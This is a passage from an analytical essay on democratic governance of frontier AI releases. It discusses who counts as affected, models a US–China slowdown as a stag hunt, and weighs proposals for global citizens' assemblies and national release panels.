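One difficulty with the all-affected principle is that nobody can tell who is affected until the decision has been made. If the panel blocks the model, nobody can use it to attack a hospital abroad, so the patients there are never affected. Robert Goodin concluded in 2007 that the principle must therefore cover everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which would give practically everyone in the world a vote on practically everything. That is absurd for a decision about a local bus route, but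 a model with a small chance of causing a global catastrophe could affect practically everyone.

Being affected by a decision doesn't always give a person a right to help make it. In Robert Nozick's example, four men propose to the same woman. Her choice matters a great deal to all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. A company might say the same about its own product, but the rejected suitors lose nothing they had a right to, while hospital patients have a right not to be attacked. A more plausible rule gives a say to people whom a decision exposes to serious harm that they have a right not to suffer. This would include the possible victims of a catastrophe but not a rival firm whose profits would fall.

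Blocking a model can also harm people in other countries. If an American panel blocks a model that can diagnose illness cheaply, patients in countries with few doctors will lose more than Americans do. The principle therefore gives outsiders a claim to be heard whether a panel blocks a model or approves it.

Some theorists would give a say in a decision only to the people who have to obey it. On that view, an American law about American companies needs no foreign votes, which explains why Canadians don't vote for Congress. But it also means a Canadian has no claim to a say when Americans accept a risk to her life, which is hard to believe.

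Most countries are also badly placed to protect themselves. Before a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, Goldberg interviewed the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, for *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*. Gill said that countries' capacity to assess and manage AI risks "remains deeply uneven". He counted 135 countries that had raised AI in their General Assembly speeches that September, up from nearly 50 a year earlier. Goldberg explains that the summit was not meant for negotiating formal rules.

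### Pacing as a stag hunt

Landemore and Tang base their case for a global assembly on game theory. They see one race nested inside another, between companies within the United States and between the American and Chinese governments. The American companies' main argument against binding rules is that China would win, so ending the outer race would remove the excuse for the inner one. Their argument has five steps:

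1. Each company and each government would do better under a shared slowdown than by racing ahead alone.
2. They race because they don't trust the others to slow down.
3. They would slow down if they had assurance, which requires verification and a witness that every party finds credible.
4. Independent evaluators inside the companies can supply part of the verification, but they can't reassure a rival while the companies engage them and define the risk thresholds.
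5. A citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity, and is independent of companies and governments, could slow development. Presumably it would be the missing witness.

The name "stag hunt" comes from a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A party of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. The stag represents development slow enough to be made safe, and the hare represents a temporary lead.

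The payoffs below are invented. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China.

| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States slows down | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the United States is sure that China will slow down, it does better to slow down too (a payoff of 4 against 3). If it is sure that China will race, it does better to race (2 against 0). If it thinks there is a chance *q* that China will slow down, then slowing down is worth 4*q* on average and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so slowing down is better when *q* is above two thirds. Both countries could prefer a mutual slowdown and still race because each was only 60% sure that the other would slow down.

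If racing ahead alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is the better choice whatever China does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Assurance is then useless, because an American government certain of Chinese restraint would still do better by racing. If the lead is worth *V* to a country, the trust it needs to hold back is 2/(6 − *V*). That is 80% when *V* is 3.5 and complete certainty when *V* is 4, so a fairly small disagreement about the value of a lead decides whether the argument works.

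Verification can raise trust and also reduce how much of it is needed. A government that would discover within weeks that its rival was racing could resume its own work and lose little. If that raises the value of slowing down alone from 0 to 1, the trust required falls from two thirds to one half.

Trust is harder to establish among more players. Suppose that ten companies have the same payoffs, that one defector is enough to ruin the slowdown, and that each company independently has a 90% chance of keeping its word. The chance that all nine of a company's rivals keep their word is then only 39%. For that chance to reach two thirds, each rival would have to be about 96% reliable.

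Landemore and Tang say the way out is assurance rather than coercion. That is convincing for the two governments, since nobody can coerce them. Within one country, a law that binds every company is simpler, and Eunews reports that Amodei thinks it would work best. He treats voluntary coordination as a substitute until such a law passes.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

The most doubtful part of the argument is the assumption that both governments would prefer a shared slowdown to a lead. According to Eunews, President Trump dismissed the September warnings as exaggerated. A government that believes they are exaggerated has little to gain from a shared slowdown. It may prefer a lead, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. It may even prefer a race between both countries to a shared slowdown, which would leave no cooperative outcome for a witness to protect.

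China's foreign ministry warned that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. It was responding partly to Amodei's call for the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. Under his plan, American companies would slow down by no more than their lead over China, and that lead would give the United States leverage in later negotiations. Beijing might reasonably see this as being asked to stay in second place. If a joint slowdown is worth 5 to the United States and only 2 to China, while racing alone is worth 3 to China, then China does better by racing even if it fully trusts the Americans. Landemore and Tang's argument depends on a slowdown with terms both sides would accept, and those terms would have to cover chip restrictions.

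These public statements are weak evidence of what either government would do, because a government that was ready to slow down would still have reason to appear reluctant before it negotiated. The industry looks more like players in a stag hunt, who would cooperate if they trusted others to do the same. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have called on Washington to back an international slowdown. In a talk in Tokyo published by archive.tw (2026), Tang quoted the request in the declaration "Pacing the Frontier" for American support in developing the "technical and governance tools" for deliberate pacing. People who ask for tools first are probably worried about whether others will comply. But governments and companies still don't agree on the risks, the safeguards required or who should set them, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal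 Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

### Whether an assembly could be the witness

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that Landemore and Tang name as having accepted outside evaluators, are both American, so their pledge can't reassure Washington about Chinese companies. It could reassure Beijing only if Beijing trusted the evaluators, and even a trusted evaluator inside a company might not know about a training run at an undisclosed data centre.

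A neutral witness isn't always necessary, but one is more attractive for AI than it was for missiles. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's sites, and each government relied on its own people. Training runs are harder to count than missiles, and an American inspector in a Chinese AI company would learn valuable secrets.

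An assembly of a hundred lay people can't detect a hidden training run, but it could choose the inspectors, set the thresholds beforehand, question the inspectors about their findings and publish a verdict. The assembly would then be vouching for the inspectors, and the value of its verdict would depend on no government having picked its members.

Washington and Beijing would both have reasons to object. In an assembly of 100 whose seats follow population, China would have about 17 members and the United States four. Washington would prefer equal numbers for the two countries, but then the assembly would no longer reflect the world's population. Beijing would object to one of the sponsors, Tang, because she is Taiwan's cyber ambassador and China claims Taiwan as its own territory. This doesn't affect whether her argument is right, but a sponsor has to be credible to every party. China's government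 could also punish Chinese members for their votes. A secret ballot would help, although Americans might still suspect that those members had instructions.

An assembly that is independent of all governments has no power to bind anyone. A national parliament can lend its authority to a panel, but there is no world parliament. The UN Security Council can issue binding orders, but the United States and China can each veto them. A treaty could give the assembly powers, but governments would write the treaty and could withdraw from it. In Tokyo, Tang urged people not to think of democracy "only within the Westphalian system", the system of sovereign states, which she expects to disappear soon. For now, the courts, police and customs officers who could stop a company all belong to sovereign states. The September proposal is most plausible in its call for a witness, which can be useful without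 the power to give orders.

### Landemore's three-tier plan

A month before the essay with Tang, Landemore set out a plan for a global constitution on AI. Given a few years, she would prefer an in-person process in as many countries as possible, ending in a global citizens' assembly and ideally combined with referendums. Because there may not be enough time for that, she proposes three tiers that run at different speeds.

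The fastest is a consultation in which chatbots ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do, what it should never be allowed to do, and who should govern it. Within months, this would produce a short interim draft, with results by region to keep disagreements visible. She expects, for instance, more emphasis on individual privacy in the West and more on development and control over data in Africa and India.

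People would then deliberate together online, with AI systems as facilitators. They would test the draft, replace parts of it and correct the reasons the AI models had given for it.

The slowest tier consists of citizens' assemblies in every country and region, ideally with referendums, followed by a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts. Landemore would have the UN convene the global assembly, partly so that technology companies do not end up owning a process they began. If time ran short, there would still be an interim draft.

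She concedes that the users of a few chatbots may not represent humanity, which would limit the draft's legitimacy. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected them instead of discarding them. She also concedes that AI models are not neutral, citing an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 frontier models with a survey of values in 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. It is hard to trace how a model turns millions of answers into a text. Several models debating one another might leave a record of the positions they had dropped, but a handful of companies would still control them all.

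Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, which quotes her plan, adds that the public should have a say in how AI is used because AI systems draw their productive power from people's own information.

Her September argument counts against the first tier. If evaluators the companies engage can't reassure a rival government, neither can a consultation the companies run on their own models. The consultation would also lack coverage where it matters most. Landemore names ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI as the services with enough reach, but none of them operates officially in mainland China. Chinese companies could hold a parallel consultation, and she does appeal to technology leaders there, but each government would then have to trust the other side's chatbots.

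The finished constitution would resemble the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments and campaigners invoke. Landemore admits that many governments violate the Universal Declaration daily. She expects states that refuse to take part to be excluded from joint safety research and from favourable arrangements for chips and computing power. These penalties would work well against a country that needs foreign chips, but they would be much weaker against the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced ones, and China, which already faces restrictions on them.

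A constitution of this sort also leaves open whether a particular model should be released, which is what a release panel has to decide. People in every region would probably support the rule "AI must never help anyone attack a hospital", but that rule wouldn't settle whether a model with a 1% chance of being used that way should go on sale.

### Global assemblies so far

The closest thing to a test is the Global Assembly on the climate and ecological crisis, which met online between October and December 2021. It had 100 members, and their selection took three steps:

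1. A computer picked 100 places on a map of the world, with densely populated places more likely to come up.
2. Local organisations near each place approached people in person and found a handful who were willing to join.
3. A lottery chose among these volunteers so that the 100 matched the world population on traits such as sex, age and education.

Recruiting through local organisations avoided the need for a list of the world's adults, which does not exist, but it made the sample depend on whom those organisations happened to approach. With one seat for about 80 million people, most countries could expect no member. In a simple random draw of 100 people worldwide, even a country the size of Britain would have a 43% chance of being left out.

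The members heard from experts through interpreters and wrote a declaration, and the organisers presented a first version at the UN climate conference in Glasgow that November. No government had promised to act on it, and it is hard to find any effect on what the negotiators agreed. The assembly showed that people from very different countries can deliberate together for weeks, but it had less power than the French climate convention, whose members could at least object that a promise to them had been broken.

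In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023), Landemore, Sorota and Tang called for a global assembly on AI alongside local ones. They pointed to the EU's four panels of 200 people as a precedent for deliberation across borders. But the EU has a common parliament and common laws, so its panels reported to institutions that could act on their proposals.

Organisers then launched a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly in New York in September 2024, during the UN's Summit of the Future, with backing from Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others, according to *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025). Patel directs the assembly and Wilson runs Iswe, the foundation behind it, so they are promoting the assembly as well as describing it. Its initial subject was climate, and its organisers planned to begin deliberations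 on AI in early 2026.

They were following an options paper on global citizen deliberation about AI, which Connected by Data, Iswe and Kiito had prepared with experts on AI and public participation. It recommended four next steps: "develop institutional docking", invest in deliberation on a large scale, create infrastructure for learning, and connect with social movements. "Docking" presumably means attaching an assembly to an institution that will receive its results. The 2021 assembly had no such attachment, and this is the only one of the four steps that the organisers can't take by themselves.

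The UN now has a forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, to which an assembly might be attached. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign with about thirty supporting organisations, wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to become part of international AI governance. It launched a white paper in July 2026, held events in Geneva, and then published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue. Connected by Data is the campaign's interim secretariat, and none of its listed supporters is a national government or a frontier developer. The campaign's programme for September consisted largely of workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. This work is useful, but it does not bring an assembly close to deciding anything about a model.

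On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risk within a year, with "independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). An assembly could contribute to that oversight, for example by deciding how much risk the framework should tolerate. But Guterres was asking governments to act, and the frontier developers' home governments would have to agree.

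A global assembly also needs a public that will debate its results. In a conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang told Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI that a global sample leaves most people uninvited, so it needs other channels of participation alongside it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues more broadly that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on lotteries and deliberation, and too little on the enduring publics that shape how people act together. This objection is strongest at the global level. When an Irish assembly reported, parties, newspapers and campaigners argued over its proposals. No comparable public exists for the whole world, so Lafont's contestatory use of panels, in which a panel's reasons start a wider argument, would have to happen country by country.

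### If development moves elsewhere

The usual objection to a national veto is that it makes the country that uses it poorer without making the world any safer. How true this is depends on which country the panel is in.

| Country of the panel | What a refusal can stop | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's home | Training and release, including abroad if the law covers the company's foreign operations | Work by foreign rivals |
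| A country that hosts the developer's data centres | Training there | Training in other countries |
| A country that only has customers | Official sales there | Development, release elsewhere and attacks from abroad |

Italy's case shows what a country can achieve from the weakest position, as a customer. In March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. ChatGPT stayed available elsewhere throughout. One country could therefore win better terms for its users, but a ban on sales would not have protected Italians from a foreigner who used the model against them. Medicines are a poor comparison because a drug that other countries approve harms hardly anyone in a country that refuses it.

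A refusal in the developer's home country is much harder to evade. A company can register a subsidiary abroad in days, but it can't quickly move its data centres, power supply and most of its researchers. The United States also applies some of its laws, including export controls, to what companies do in other countries. The more serious worry about a US refusal is that a Chinese company will take the lead and release something worse.

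Whether a veto makes the world more dangerous depends partly on how much it raises the chance that a rival releases its own model. Suppose an American model has a 1% chance of enabling a catastrophe, and a Chinese rival, assumed here to be less careful, is working on a model with a 2% chance. If the American model goes on sale and the rival has a 50% chance of releasing its own, the total risk is about 1% + (50% × 2%), or 2%. If an American veto encourages the rival and raises its chance of release to 70%, the total falls to 70% × 2%, or 1.4%. But if the veto raised the rival's chance of release from 20% to 80%, the total would rise from 1.4% to 1.6%.

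A veto on an American model backfires only if it causes enough additional foreign releases. If China will build the model anyway, as some people argue, the veto causes no additional releases, and blocking the American model removes one of two dangers. The objection is stronger if both models allow the same attacks, because the veto would then only delay them. Even a few months' delay can be worthwhile if hospitals use it to repair their systems. The objection is strongest when the American model would help defenders more than attackers, because the veto would then remove protection while the foreign threat grew.

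A panel's mandate could also include Amodei's limit on a slowdown. If the Americans are eight months ahead, the panel could order a pause of at most eight months without letting China overtake them. A company that dislikes the pause will want the estimate of the lead to be short, so the panel should get it from people with no stake in the release, as a range rather than a single number.

A panel could also vote for a pause that begins only when China adopts an equivalent one. Some American states have made a similarly conditional agreement to award their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote, which takes effect only when states with a majority of the electors have joined. In the stag hunt, a conditional pause removes the outcome each country fears most, which is slowing down alone. Each country would still need a way to verify that the other had stopped.

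A matching Chinese panel would have some precedent. In 2005 Fishkin helped officials in Zeguo, a township in eastern China, run a deliberative poll on which public works to build. More than 200 randomly selected residents considered 30 projects, and the local legislature adopted their priorities. But residents could disagree about roads and sewage works without contradicting national policy, which may be harder with AI, a technology that Beijing treats as strategic. An American government would probably give little weight to a Chinese panel that endorsed Beijing's position.

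None of these arrangements gives a vote to people in countries without frontier companies. Those countries could jointly refuse a model, which would be far more effective than Italy's order because a company can do without one market of 60 million people more easily than without the EU, India and Brazil together. An American law could also reserve 10 of the panel's 100 seats for people drawn by lottery from the rest of the world. If a release needed 75 votes, these ten could block it with only 16 Americans. They would also take part in the panel's discussion of how much danger to accept for everyone else.
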